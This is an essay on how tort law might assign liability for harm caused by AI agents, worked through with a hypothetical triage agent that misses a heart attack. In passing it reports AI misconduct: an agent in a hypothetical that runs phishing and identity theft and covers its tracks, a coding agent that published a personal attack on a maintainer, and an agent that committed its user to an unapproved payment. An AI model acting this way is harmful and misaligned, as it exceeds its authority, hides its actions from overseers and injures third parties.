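Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, helped design the 2025 Senate version. In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), he stated its principle that if an AI system does something for which a human would be liable, "the victim should not be left without recourse".

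He thinks courts ask too narrow a question in ordinary negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects them to treat AI similarly, asking whether the developer skipped a well-established safety technique but not whether it should have released the system at all. If the established techniques aren't good enough, a developer can use all of them and still release something dangerous.

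In his view, products liability doesn't fill the gap. It applies only to commercial sellers of products, so it may not cover AI that a company offers free or as a service. Claims about defective design also tend to depend on whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to the test for negligence.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives an example in which nobody would be liable. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not find out. The victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may be none. Weil thinks that if the user and any intermediaries are innocent, "the buck should stop with the model developer".

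That example supports the bill better than the ordinary chest-pain call does, since the triage developer could have used a simple test to find the textbook cases its agent missed. But if the developer and clinic did everything reasonable, the caller with the heavy arm is in the same position as the phishing victims.

Weil also stresses that outsiders can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere, which was a reason to limit the 2025 bill to people who were not using the model. That limit might have excluded the patient in the triage case as a user because he spoke to the agent, even though he had no more choice about it than an outsider would. Gilrein (2025), writing in *HB 5224* for the technology trade group TechNet, complained that the bill did not specify whether "user" meant the deployer, the consumer or both. The 2026 version didn't define the word either.

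TechNet's *HB 8052* (2026), a letter opposing the 2026 bill, argues that liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. This is the letter's weakest point, because a developer that has to pay for its agent's careless mistakes saves money whenever it prevents one. The bill also gives the developer a defence if the agent performs as well as a competent person.

TechNet had a stronger argument about developers who publish their models for anyone to modify. These developers could be liable for uses they knew nothing about if whoever modified or used the model was not careless. TechNet also objected that no human standard of care covers everything a general-purpose model can do, and that presuming a state of mind treats statistical software as a person. The objection about human standards matters less when the system has a specific job, because the bill compares the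 system with people doing that job.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition's *H.8052, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) argued that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step. Developers often cannot see how deployers use their models, and deployers are often better placed to manage the risks. That is a good reason to hold the clinic liable for how it uses the triage agent, but a weaker reason to excuse the developer when the clinic has used it properly. The letter described the bill as covering only harm to non-users, although the sponsors had dropped that limit.

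Rose (2026), a member of a local privacy group, told the committee that the industry's newness was no reason to protect it from being held accountable in court.

Neither version passed. According to FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), on 11 February 2025, the date on Weil's and TechNet's testimony, a House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, and a Senate committee did the same with the companion bill, S 358, five weeks later. Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (2026) lists, among the bills that failed in the 2026 session, a House bill to let "individuals injured by artificial intelligence" sue.

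### Holding a car to a human driver's standard

The comparison with a person has gone furthest in driving, partly because everyone knows roughly what a good driver does. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

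This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. In 2022 the government pointed out that the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. The 6% miss rate in the triage example is also an average, so it includes nurses in those conditions. If a rested and well-trained nurse missed 3%, an agent that missed 4% would fail this standard.

The Act is still coming into effect. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence to help it write the safety principles. It also announced that pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services could start in spring 2026, and that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

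The standard of a careful and competent driver helps determine which vehicles may use the roads, but not who wins a claim for damages. An injured person can instead claim against the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act. A vehicle could also meet the required safety level overall and still, on one occasion, do something no careful driver would do.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, would decide the claim itself by the human standard. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove negligently, the manufacturer would pay. A good average safety record would not excuse a crash that a careful human driver would have avoided.

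Much of this view's appeal is practical. Huberman describes a similar proposal by Jeffrey Gurney, who warns that a products liability case over an everyday crash needs expensive expert evidence about algorithms and sensor data. If a self-driving car crosses the centre line where a reasonable driver would not have, Gurney would hold the manufacturer liable without that evidence.

Oscar Nilsson's lawyers took this approach in *Nilsson v. General Motors*. On 7 December 2017, Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco near a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt. The car began moving from the centre lane into the left lane, then aborted the lane change when the gap shrank, according to Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*. As it returned to the centre lane, it collided with Nilsson, who had been passing on the right.

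The complaint quoted in *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018) alleged that General Motors breached its duty because its vehicle "drove in such a negligent manner" that it veered into the next lane without regard for a passing motorcyclist. The allegation treats the car's driving as negligent, whether or not there was a mistake in its design or testing.

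General Motors gave a different account in its accident report, according to AutoTrader.ca's *Motorcyclist taking GM to court over self driving Bolt crash* (2018), saying that the Bolt had already re-centred itself when Nilsson, who was riding between two lanes, moved over and hit it. Police blamed him in their report for passing on the right. A court could have treated this like a dispute between two human drivers and asked whether a careful driver who abandoned a lane change would have checked for a motorcycle first. But the parties resolved the case by June 2018, so no judge ruled on whether a car can drive negligently.

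### The chest-pain call under this test

Under this view, the man with chest pain has a strong case because a competent triage nurse would have sent an ambulance, but he would still have to prove causation. The caller with the heavy arm would win on the same basis, even though nobody had been careless.

Who pays depends on the version. Under Huberman's version, the clinic pays, which is simplest for the patient because he knows whom he called. Under H 8052, the developer would have paid if the clinic had been careful. Weil reads the similar Senate bill as requiring the claimant to prove that no user or intermediary was at fault. The patient's lawyer would therefore probably have sued both the clinic and the developer and argued that one of them must be liable.

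The clinic might call the agent a "virtual receptionist" and argue for the lower standard in *Darnley*, but the agent should be compared with a nurse because it was doing a nurse's job.

Other agents have no obvious human counterpart. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and burns it down through a malfunction. No single occupation does that work, so it is hard to say whose competence should set the standard. He also sees a problem with using professionals' error rates as the standard once most of them rely on the same model. The model would then match the profession by definition, even when it was wrong. A court could avoid this by asking what a competent nurse would have done without the agent, but that question gets harder to answer as fewer nurses work that way.

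### Whether a human standard asks too little

Machines can do things people can't. A self-driving car's radar may detect a pedestrian in fog when no human driver could see her. If the car fails to respond to the signal and hits her, a simple comparison with a human driver would excuse it.

The law can adjust this comparison for what the agent knows or can detect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats a person's exceptional skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances a court considers when judging that person's care. A driver who knew the pedestrian was there would have to brake, however thick the fog, and a court could expect the same of a car whose radar had detected her. A triage agent that could read the caller's medical record during the call should take account of a previous heart attack noted in it.

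The human comparison works less well when the agent could easily have been better. If a cheap update would have halved the agent's misses on vague symptoms, comparing it with a nurse would not reveal that. Abbott would eventually base the standard on machine performance. A more modest answer is to treat the human standard as a minimum and keep the ordinary negligence claim against the developer for failing to install the update. The 2025 Rhode Island bill would have allowed that claim, but the absolute defence in the 2026 version might have barred it.

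### Whether it punishes a system that is safer overall

The opposite objection is that the clinic could pay more for negligence with a safer system. Suppose that one in five non-textbook misses, by nurses or by the agent, is negligent. Per 1,000 emergencies, the clinic would then pay for about 13 of the nurses' 60 misses (the 1 textbook miss and about 12 of the other 59) and 20 of the agent's 40 (all 15 textbook misses and 5 of the other 25). At $100,000 each, that is about $1.3 million with nurses and $2 million with the agent, although the agent misses 20 fewer emergencies.

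A real drawback of this view is that a clinic that looked only at its legal bill might go back to nurses, and more patients would be harmed. But the clinic could instead keep the agent and send textbook callers to a nurse, which would prevent 14 of the agent's misses. That would leave 26 misses, of which the clinic would pay for 6, at a total of $600,000. As long as the referrals cost less than the $1.4 million they save, the clinic would be better off with this arrangement.

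Supporters can also reply that the law treats people the same way. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of lives still has to compensate a patient if she carelessly leaves a swab inside him, but this doesn't mean she should stop operating. Likewise, a court can award compensation to the man with chest pain without finding that the clinic was wrong to use the agent.

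## The view that the agent should be judged against a reasonable AI

Comparing the triage agent with a nurse works well while nurses still answer similar calls and agents are not much better at answering them. Some legal scholars expect that to change, so they propose a standard of care that takes other AI systems into account. Their proposals have similar names (the reasonable computer, the reasonable algorithm, reasonable AI and the reasonable agent) but lead to different results for the man with crushing chest pain.

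### Judging the act once the machine has proved safer

Abbott starts by noting that a victim has to prove negligence if a person caused the injury, but can usually rely on products liability if a machine caused the same injury. The supplier (the manufacturer or seller) then has to pay however careful it was. He worries that this difference discourages firms from replacing people with safer machines, and he uses three crane accidents to explain what he would change.

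In one example, a crane operator misjudges where to set down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. The crane is only a tool, and the operator is liable for carelessness. In another, the operator does nothing wrong, but the crane is defective and tips over onto a passer-by, so its manufacturer and retailer are strictly liable. In the last, a computer operates the crane with nobody in the cab, misjudges the location and drops the frame.

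The law currently treats a computer's mistake as a product defect, like a crane tipping over. Abbott thinks it is more like a mistake by the crane's operator, because the computer was doing a worker's job and went wrong in the way a worker might. He would therefore apply negligence, but only if the supplier proves that, more likely than not, the computer is safer on average than a person. The computer doesn't have to have replaced a particular worker, as long as it does something a person could reasonably have done. A person could drive a robotaxi but could not stand in for its engine, so a faulty engine would stay under strict liability.

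Once the supplier has proved this, the court would look at what the computer did and ignore how anyone designed or marketed it. The supplier would still pay any damages, since a computer owns nothing. Abbott considers making the owner pay instead, much as an employer pays for an employee's negligence, but he thinks manufacturers can better improve the safety of their products.

The triage agent's lower total miss rate should be enough to move the case into negligence, despite its poor record on textbook cases. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that has fewer crashes than people overall but hits more white cars. He would apply negligence even in a case about a white car, assuming those crashes don't do disproportionate harm. That assumption may not hold for the clinic, because a missed heart attack could easily do more harm than most other misses.

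The developer would still lose the chest-pain case, because a nurse should have recognised crushing chest pain. The caller with the heavy arm would also win. Abbott gives the example of diagnostic software that is better than doctors in general but worse at detecting lung cancer. He expects the supplier to be liable in negligence if a physician should have detected the cancer. At this stage the agent is still compared with a competent person, and the result for an obvious miss is the same as under the view that treats the agent like a nurse.

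The rule makes a bigger difference to the less obvious misses. If strict liability covers every miss, as Abbott assumes, the developer would owe compensation for 40 misses per 1,000 emergencies, or $4 million at $100,000 each. Under negligence, it would owe compensation for 20, or $2 million, if one in five of the non-textbook misses is careless, as assumed earlier. The other 20 patients would get nothing, just as they would if a nurse had reasonably missed the same symptoms.

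Abbott assumes that products liability applies, which is less certain for software than for cranes. In England it probably doesn't cover pure software yet, so a patient there may already have to prove that the developer was careless in building or testing the agent. Abbott's rule would help that patient, who would only have to show that the advice itself was careless.

The developer could also lose the benefit of the rule if its figures turned out to be wrong. Abbott supposes that Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles from its self-driving cars, but claimants show that the real figure is one per 50 million. In that case, he argues, Tesla should again be strictly liable. He rejects letting manufacturers rely on good-faith predictions because that would put "foxes in charge of guarding henhouses".

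### When people have to match the computer

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would reverse the comparison and have courts judge people by what a computer would have done. In his example, a driver travelling at 40 mph on a dry road hits a child who runs out 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car stops in about 100 feet under automated control, the driver would be liable, even if no human driver could have reacted in time.

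The claimant would first have to show that a computer could have done the task and that it was practicable for the defendant to use one. A flawless self-driving car that cost $1 million would not set the standard for ordinary motorists. A computer also would not set the standard where regulations require a human operator. Where a computer did set the standard, people could still drive, but they would have to pay for any accident that a computer would have avoided.

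This rule would be severe for nurses. Outside the 15 textbook cases, nurses miss 59 emergencies per 1,000 and the agent misses 25, so the agent would have caught at least 34 that nurses miss. A clinic that could have used the agent but kept its nurses would be negligent in all 34, even if no nurse could have done better.

The rule would also excuse a nurse who misses the one textbook heart attack that the agent would have missed, because the nurse did no worse than the agent. Abbott accepts this kind of result in a more sympathetic case. In his example, a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice. A human driver who skids on black ice, without being careless by human standards, would not be liable if the computer would have crashed too. That seems fair to the driver, but it would be strange to excuse a nurse who ignored crushing chest pain.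 A court could avoid this by treating the human standard as a minimum.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) raises a different objection, that the benefits may not extend beyond driving. Fewer road deaths might justify judging human drivers against machines. In exchange trading, where people and algorithms also work side by side, the same rule might eliminate jobs without making anyone safer.

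At this later stage, computers would also have to perform as well as other computers. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, a court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. Abbott mentions the customary, average and safest technology as possible standards but does not choose between them.

The choice of standard could decide the chest-pain case. Suppose three rival triage agents would miss 0, 2 and 13 of the 15 textbook calls, and the one that misses 13 has most of the market. The man wins easily if the standard is the safest rival, and probably also if it is the average, since the rivals miss only 5 of the 15 on average. But if the standard is the agent most clinics use, he may well lose. Abbott is not very worried about the details because he expects computers to cause few accidents by then. That is less reassuring for a patient whose agent is excellent overall but shares a gap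 with its main rival.

### Allowing for what machines can and cannot do

Machines fail differently from people, and a court has to decide whether that should count for or against them. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that takes these differences into account. Several scholars had already suggested such a standard, but in her view nobody had addressed how a court would apply it.

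Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) had earlier explained why the problem was new. The law could treat cruise control and automatic parking as ordinary products because they took over physical and computational tasks. Self-learning algorithms can replace a professional's judgement because they draw their own conclusions from databases of past cases. A patient can now receive the same wrong diagnosis from a doctor or an algorithm. Chagal-Feferkorn points out that treating the algorithm as a "mere tool" can lead to anomalous results, because the two mistakes fall under different rules.

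She concludes that the idea of reasonableness generally works for self-learning algorithms, as long as courts consider the algorithms' particular strengths and weaknesses. The aims are to promote safety and compensate victims without discouraging useful technology.

In the triage case, most of the agent's strengths would raise the standard. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, and it can ask every caller the full list of questions however long the queue is.

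The weaknesses are harder to deal with. Speech software may struggle with a strong accent or a bad line, and a court might reasonably expect the agent to pass such calls to a nurse rather than understand every word. But missing textbook heart attacks is also a weakness of this agent, and allowing for it would mean judging the agent by the agent's own abilities, which *Vaughan v. Menlove* rules out. The court should probably allow only for weaknesses that well-built triage agents share and cannot reasonably overcome. The agent's failure to react to crushing chest pain would then almost certainly be unreasonable, since even a simple list of symptoms could have caught that symptom.

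*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on preventing AI systems from making false statements, suggests a more concrete way to make these allowances. It treats a false statement as negligent if the AI could feasibly have recognised at the time that the statement was likely to be false. The AI might have an excuse if it lacked the relevant information, but not if it could easily have looked it up. It might also have an excuse if it was less capable than the people and systems that later established the truth, or had spent less time on the question. One way to test what was feasible is to put other AI systems with a similar purpose in the same situation.

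This would be easy to try with the chest-pain call. The clinic has a recording, so an expert could play it to other triage agents and see what they advise. No one could argue that the agent lacked information, because the man had described his symptoms.

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, avoids most of these questions by keeping the human standard. AI now works in areas where human behaviour has set the norm, so she would look to the rules that already govern that behaviour.

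### One miss rate for people and machines together

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that negligence depend solely on whether an AI causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. He thinks a standard based only on people would be too low, because AI can and should do better than them at many tasks. But AI systems alone often can't provide a standard, because there may be too few to compare.

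The combined rate is an average weighted by how much of the work each group does. If AI handles a share s of the calls and misses a emergencies per 1,000, and nurses handle the rest and miss h, then

combined rate = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Suppose AI handles 30% of triage calls and misses 40 emergencies per 1,000, while nurses still miss 60. The combined rate is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54. The clinic's agent misses 40, so it is not negligent. Now suppose better agents reduce the AI average to 25, and AI handles 90% of calls. The combined rate falls to 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 60 = 28.5, so the same agent is negligent. The table shows how the result depends on both changes.

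| Average AI misses per 1,000 | AI's share of calls | Combined rate | Agent that misses 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 30% | 54 | Not negligent |
| 40 | 90% | 42 | Not negligent |
| 25 | 30% | 49.5 | Not negligent |
| 25 | 90% | 28.5 | Negligent |

If AI systems average 25 misses, the old agent becomes negligent only when AI handles more than about 57% of calls. Until then, the nurses' higher miss rate keeps the combined rate high enough for the agent to meet the standard. If every AI system misses 40, the combined rate never falls below 40, even if AI handles every call, so a market of equally flawed agents could meet the standard indefinitely.

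The man with chest pain gets nothing while the combined rate is 54. Diamantis confirmed in a June 2024 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, that there would be no liability even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the AI causes fewer accidents than the current baseline. His article was still a draft at the time. The proposal therefore treats an obvious miss the same as an understandable one. Ramakrishnan would instead import into negligence law the malfunction doctrine from products liability, under which a product's failure can itself be evidence of a defect.

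The company is liable for the accidents its AI causes if their rate is above the baseline. Read literally, this includes emergencies that no nurse would have recognised. With a baseline of 54 per 1,000, the developer of an agent that misses 53 would owe nothing, while the developer of one that misses 55 would owe compensation for all 55, or $5.5 million at $100,000 each. Courts don't normally face this jump because they consider each mistake separately.

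The proposal has a practical advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it as a middle ground between strict liability and ordinary fault that avoids examining an AI system's inner workings. A court would need reliable miss rates, but not an explanation of why the agent ignored the man's symptoms. The proposal may also suit jurors, who in Jaeger's experiments judged reasonableness by how other people behave.

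Using a combined miss rate as the standard fits less well with the rest of negligence law. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) considers how quickly a grocery shop should clean up a spill. A court might look at how long other shops take, but reasonable care is "not simply a matter of counting", because it also involves a judgement about what shops ought to do. A combined miss rate measures industry custom, and under *The T.J. Hooper* custom doesn't settle whether care was reasonable.

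The Hand formula also gives a different result, because the clinic could be negligent under it for leaving out a cheap referral rule even though the agent already performs better than Diamantis's baseline. A court could still let the patient sue the clinic separately for that omission, but this would restore much of the liability that the reasonable-AI rule is meant to limit.

### A standard met by design features

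In *Acting with AI*, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that doesn't depend on miss rates. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people fit their plans together, respond to each other and know what they are jointly trying to do. An AI agent can appear to do this, and users may trust it as they would a competent partner. Yao would expect developers to build in safeguards for when the agent's actions depart from the user's plan.

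In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay that sum, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access to Davos, but he had not seen or approved the sponsorship.

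The standard requires four features. Some would have helped Heyneman a great deal, but their likely effect on the chest-pain call is more limited.

| Feature | What it requires | Likely effect on the chest-pain call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint verification gates | Before an act that is irreversible, financially significant or legally important, or that affects third parties, the agent describes the act and gets approval | Prevents the miss if a competent nurse has to approve the advice |
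| Epistemic transparency | When people may rely on its advice, the interface shows confidence, sources, uncertainty and gaps in training | Helps if the agent is unsure, but not if it is confidently wrong |
| Runtime grounding | The agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goals, especially in long or sensitive tasks | May catch the miss if the check includes an outside evaluator |
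| Forensic logging | The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions | Shows what the agent advised but does not prevent the miss |

Yao mainly discusses agents that do something their users never wanted. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to write code and blog posts, and had not read this one. The triage agent, by contrast, was doing its assigned task of sorting patients, but did it badly. Asking the caller to confirm that he wanted to wait until tomorrow would have been useless, because he had called to find out whether he should.

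The payment agent is a better fit. A large payment to a new account is financially significant, so the agent would have to describe it and wait for approval. But the description would have to mention that the bank details changed the day before, because a message with only the supplier's name and the amount would look right to a bookkeeper who expected the invoice.

An agent can also go beyond its instructions with the user's permission. If a user knowingly switches on an autonomous mode after clear and specific warnings, Yao would let a court assign that user part of the blame. General permission to send replies would not cover inventing damaging claims about someone else. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations, and the standard would extend that practice to acts with serious legal or financial consequences.

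Yao argues that judges can check whether these features exist more easily than they can assess an AI's outputs, which would require machine-learning expertise. When the agent misses an obvious warning sign, its output is probably easier to assess than its features. Any juror can see that a man with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, but an expert may be needed to judge whether the agent's grounding checks were adequate.

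The man may still have a claim because of how the agent presented its advice. Yao compares a person who follows an agent's recommendation with a professional who relies on a consultant. The professional has to question the advice, but needs honest information about how certain it is. If the interface overstates the certainty of a wrong recommendation, the developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation. A patient can't question the advice as a professional would, so firm advice to wait would count strongly against the developer. The claim would be weaker if the agent had said that it was unsure and that he should see a doctor, even though the advice to wait was just as wrong.

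The logging requirement could help patients under all four proposals. If the company failed to keep proper records, Yao would let a court treat that as evidence of a defective design, assume the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or shift the burden of proof to the company. This prevents the company with the most to lose from benefiting by recording as little as possible. Yao accepts that the other features still need testing. Users may get used to approving every request, and too many signs of uncertainty may overload them.

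### Four results for the same call

The four proposals disagree about the chest-pain call largely because they examine different things: the advice, the overall miss rate or the design.

| Proposal | Rule | Comparator | Verdict on the obvious miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbott | Negligence replaces strict liability once the supplier proves that the system is safer than people on average | A competent person, and later other computers | Negligent now; later it depends on which computers set the standard |
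| Chagal-Feferkorn | The algorithm has to be reasonable, allowing for how machines and people differ | A reasonable algorithm | Probably negligent, unless a court excuses this weakness |
| Diamantis | An AI is negligent if it causes injury more often than everyone doing the same task | All people and AI systems doing the task | Not negligent at a combined rate of 54, negligent at 28.5 |
| *Acting with AI* | The developer has to build in four design features | None, since the standard is a set of features | Depends on the safeguards and on how certain the advice sounded |

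### Choosing the task, the data and the comparison group

Diamantis's rule requires a court to define the agent's task. If the task is telephone triage, the agent's 40 misses are below the combined rate of 54. But the man's lawyer could define the task as recognising textbook emergencies. Suppose nurses miss 1 textbook case per 1,000 emergencies, as in the clinic's figures, and AI handles 30% of calls and misses 15 per 1,000, as this agent does. The combined rate for textbook misses is then 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.2 per 1,000 emergencies. The agent's rate is higher, so under this rule it is negligent if the task is recognising textbook emergencies but not if the task is triage.

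Neither definition is obviously wrong. The narrow one is closer to what the man complains about, but a claimant who can choose the task after the accident can define it to fit the agent's mistakes, and almost any system would look negligent by that measure. It would be fairer to set the categories in advance, perhaps in the legislation that Diamantis expects states to use for his proposal. This is less of a problem for Abbott because he uses the overall average only to decide whether negligence applies, and a court then looks at the individual act.

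The comparison also depends on whether the court counts injuries or measures harm. Diamantis describes the rule in terms of how often an AI causes injury, but in a passage that *Law Proofing the Future* quotes, he refers to the "weighted average of harm". If a textbook miss does three times as much harm as another miss and is counted as three, the nurses' total is 62 and the agent's is 70, so the agent is now the more dangerous. The order changes once a textbook miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm. Abbott's developer would face the same difficulty, since it has to prove that its agent is safer, not merely that it makes fewer mistakes.

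The comparison group can be misleading even when everyone agrees on the task. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that finding a like-for-like human baseline for self-driving vehicles is complicated. The same is true of triage. Suppose nurses and agents both miss 20 of every 1,000 easy emergencies and 100 of every 1,000 hard ones. If half of the nurses' emergencies are hard, they miss 60 per 1,000. If only a quarter of the agent's are hard, because the clinic sends its most complicated patients to nurses, the agent misses 40 per 1,000. These are exactly the clinic's figures, but in this example the agent is no better than the nurses at catching either easy or hard emergencies.

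Koopman and Widen also warn about shifting risk onto other people while reducing it overall. For instance, if most of the agent's textbook misses affected callers who spoke through an interpreter, those patients could be worse off than before even though total misses had fallen. An overall average or a combined rate would not show this.

Getting the data would be harder for a clinic than for a car company. Crashes usually leave damage and often a police report, but a missed emergency may leave no trace if the caller recovers, goes to another hospital or dies at home. The developer and the clinic also hold most of the records, and a patient would have to pay an expert to challenge them. Abbott trusts claimants' lawyers to expose false safety figures, which is realistic for a fleet of cars but less so for a single claim by a man who had a heart attack.

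Even honestly reported figures can be too imprecise. If a clinic counted 40 misses in 1,000 emergencies, the agent's true rate could plausibly be from about 29 to 54 per 1,000. The top of that range is the combined rate in the first example, so 1,000 emergencies would barely be enough to show that the agent had a lower rate. Developers could pool data from many clinics, but they often update their systems, so a court would have to decide whether last year's record is good enough evidence of how the version that answered the man's call performs.

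If most agents share the same weakness, comparing an agent with more of them doesn't help. *Truthful AI* suggests that evaluators could develop their own AI system as a benchmark when the existing systems all have similar incentives and make similar false statements. For triage, a public body could build a benchmark agent and test it on recorded emergencies. This would stop developers from benefiting from each other's failures, but the public body would have to decide how many heart attacks with typical symptoms its agent may miss.

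## The view that liability should not depend on fault

Comparing the agent with a nurse or with other AI systems takes a lot of evidence, and the patient gets nothing if the agent met the standard. Strict liability would make this comparison unnecessary, because the patient would only have to show that the agent caused the harm. Some scholars want this rule whenever AI replaces a person, and others want it only for accidents that nobody can explain. The law on defective products already comes close to strict liability in places, and the EU is extending that law to software from December 2026.

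### Accidents that nobody can explain

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, sees no need for new rules as long as people can trace a machine's mistake to a human one, such as a programming error. He is more concerned about a machine like HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its ship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If HAL's makers had built in a rule never to harm a human, and HAL had learned to break it, it would be hard to say what they did wrong.

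He expects driverless cars to have a few accidents like this. Since the law doesn't usually leave the cost with injured people who did nothing wrong, he would treat the accident itself as proof of a defect, even when there is compelling evidence that there was none. He calls this a restatement of *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule that an accident can be evidence of negligence if that kind of accident rarely happens without negligence. But his version goes further, because a defendant can normally rebut that evidence with its own.

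His main precedent is Toyota. The company received more than 60,000 complaints about cars that accelerated by themselves, and engineers never identified a specific defect. An Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million, apparently because it thought the car was a more likely cause than the driver, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 injury cases. Because the complaints followed a pattern, the precedent supports a claim about a single strange accident less well than a claim about the triage agent, whose misses of textbook warning signs would also form a pattern.

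*An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) quotes Vladeck's four policy reasons for liability without fault. Compensating blameless victims is valuable in itself. The machine's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Nobody has to pay for a lawsuit over fault that no one can establish. A predictable rule may also encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one.

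If nobody knows what caused the harm, the manufacturer can't easily recover its money from a supplier. Vladeck therefore suggests that the companies that built the machine together could share the liability, as a kind of insurance that courts impose on them. Alternatively, the car could be a legal person with its own insurance policy and a switch that disables it if the policy lapses.

The chest-pain caller could probably claim compensation without this special rule, because somebody skipped an obvious test. Nobody was careless in the case of the caller with the heavy arm, so the developer would have to pay him only under the rule.

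The rule is harder to apply to triage than to driving, though. A crash is obviously an accident, but a missed emergency counts as one only if the caller should have received different advice. If the caller's symptoms were so vague that no nurse would have sent help, a court would first have to decide whether the agent malfunctioned at all.

### Handing care to something that cannot give it

Tilley (2022) argues in *Just Strict Liability* that a firm can wrong people by using a machine even if the decision to use it was reasonable. She describes care as a series of steps in which people perceive another person, use tacit knowledge to judge how that person is likely to behave, and adjust what they are doing in time to avoid an injury. Many negligence rules address a failure at one of these steps. Someone who hands the whole task to dynamite or an algorithm has given up the ability to take any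 of them.

On this account, strict liability for blasting responds to a real wrong. Most scholars instead justify it as a policy for spreading costs or controlling unusual dangers. Tilley worries that this justification lets courts weaken strict liability whenever they favour an activity for economic reasons.

She would apply negligence when AI assists a person who keeps control, as in a car that helps its driver, and strict liability when AI replaces the person. If a nurse took the calls and software suggested questions to her, the clinic would be liable only for carelessness. If the agent answered the calls alone, the clinic would have to pay for any harm the agent caused, even if the agent missed fewer emergencies than nurses do.

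When the man described crushing chest pain, nobody who could have been alarmed by it was listening. This captures a feature of obvious misses that a comparison of miss rates leaves out.

But the comparison with dynamite has become less convincing, because a current triage agent, unlike lit dynamite, can ask a follow-up question and revise its advice. Tilley could reply that this only imitates care, because the software still doesn't grasp what the caller's life means to him. That may be true, but patients also get no human care when the agent catches an emergency that a nurse would have missed, and they would probably not feel wronged. Her theory also gives no special weight to how obvious the missed signs were, because it treats handing over the task as the wrong in every case.

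### Three kinds of defect

Products liability is the most developed body of law that doesn't formally require fault. American law recognises three main kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Liability is strict in a straightforward sense only for manufacturing defects.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A copy of the triage agent that lost its heart questions during installation would have such a defect. The ordinary chest-pain miss is less clear because every copy of the agent makes it. The man's lawyer could point out that the developer's own specification required the agent to recognise heart attacks, but a court may well regard a fault that all copies share as part of the design.

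Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the claimant has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

Vladeck illustrates both with *Arnold v. Reuther*, a Louisiana case from 1957. Mrs Arnold hurried into a New Orleans street and Mr Reuther's car hit her. The court excused him because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs time to react. Vladeck then imagines her in front of a driverless car. Suppose the industry's standard is that such cars can avoid a pedestrian they detect 12 feet away. If this car detected her at 15 feet and still hit her, she would probably win under either test. Now suppose the standard is 15 feet and the car detected her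 at 12. She would need an engineer to show that a shorter distance was feasible, and probably an economist to show that it was worth the money.

The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula. An alternative design is reasonable if

extra cost of the safer design < reduction in probability of harm × loss

The rule that sends textbook callers to a nurse was worth $1,400 per emergency under the Hand formula. If it costs $500 per emergency, leaving it out is a design defect as well as negligent. Suppose further training would prevent 5 of the agent's less obvious misses and cost $800 per emergency. At $100,000 a miss, that training is worth only $500 per emergency, so the agent isn't defective without it. The court formally judges the product, not the developer's conduct, but it needs much the same evidence.

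The developer might argue that an agent's design can't be defective if the agent misses fewer emergencies than nurses do. It could cite a New Hampshire airbag case, *Connelly v. Hyundai*, in which an appeals court accepted that a jury could find an overly aggressive airbag not defective because the system saved many more lives than it took. The man would answer that his alternative is the same agent with a referral rule, which would keep nearly all the benefit.

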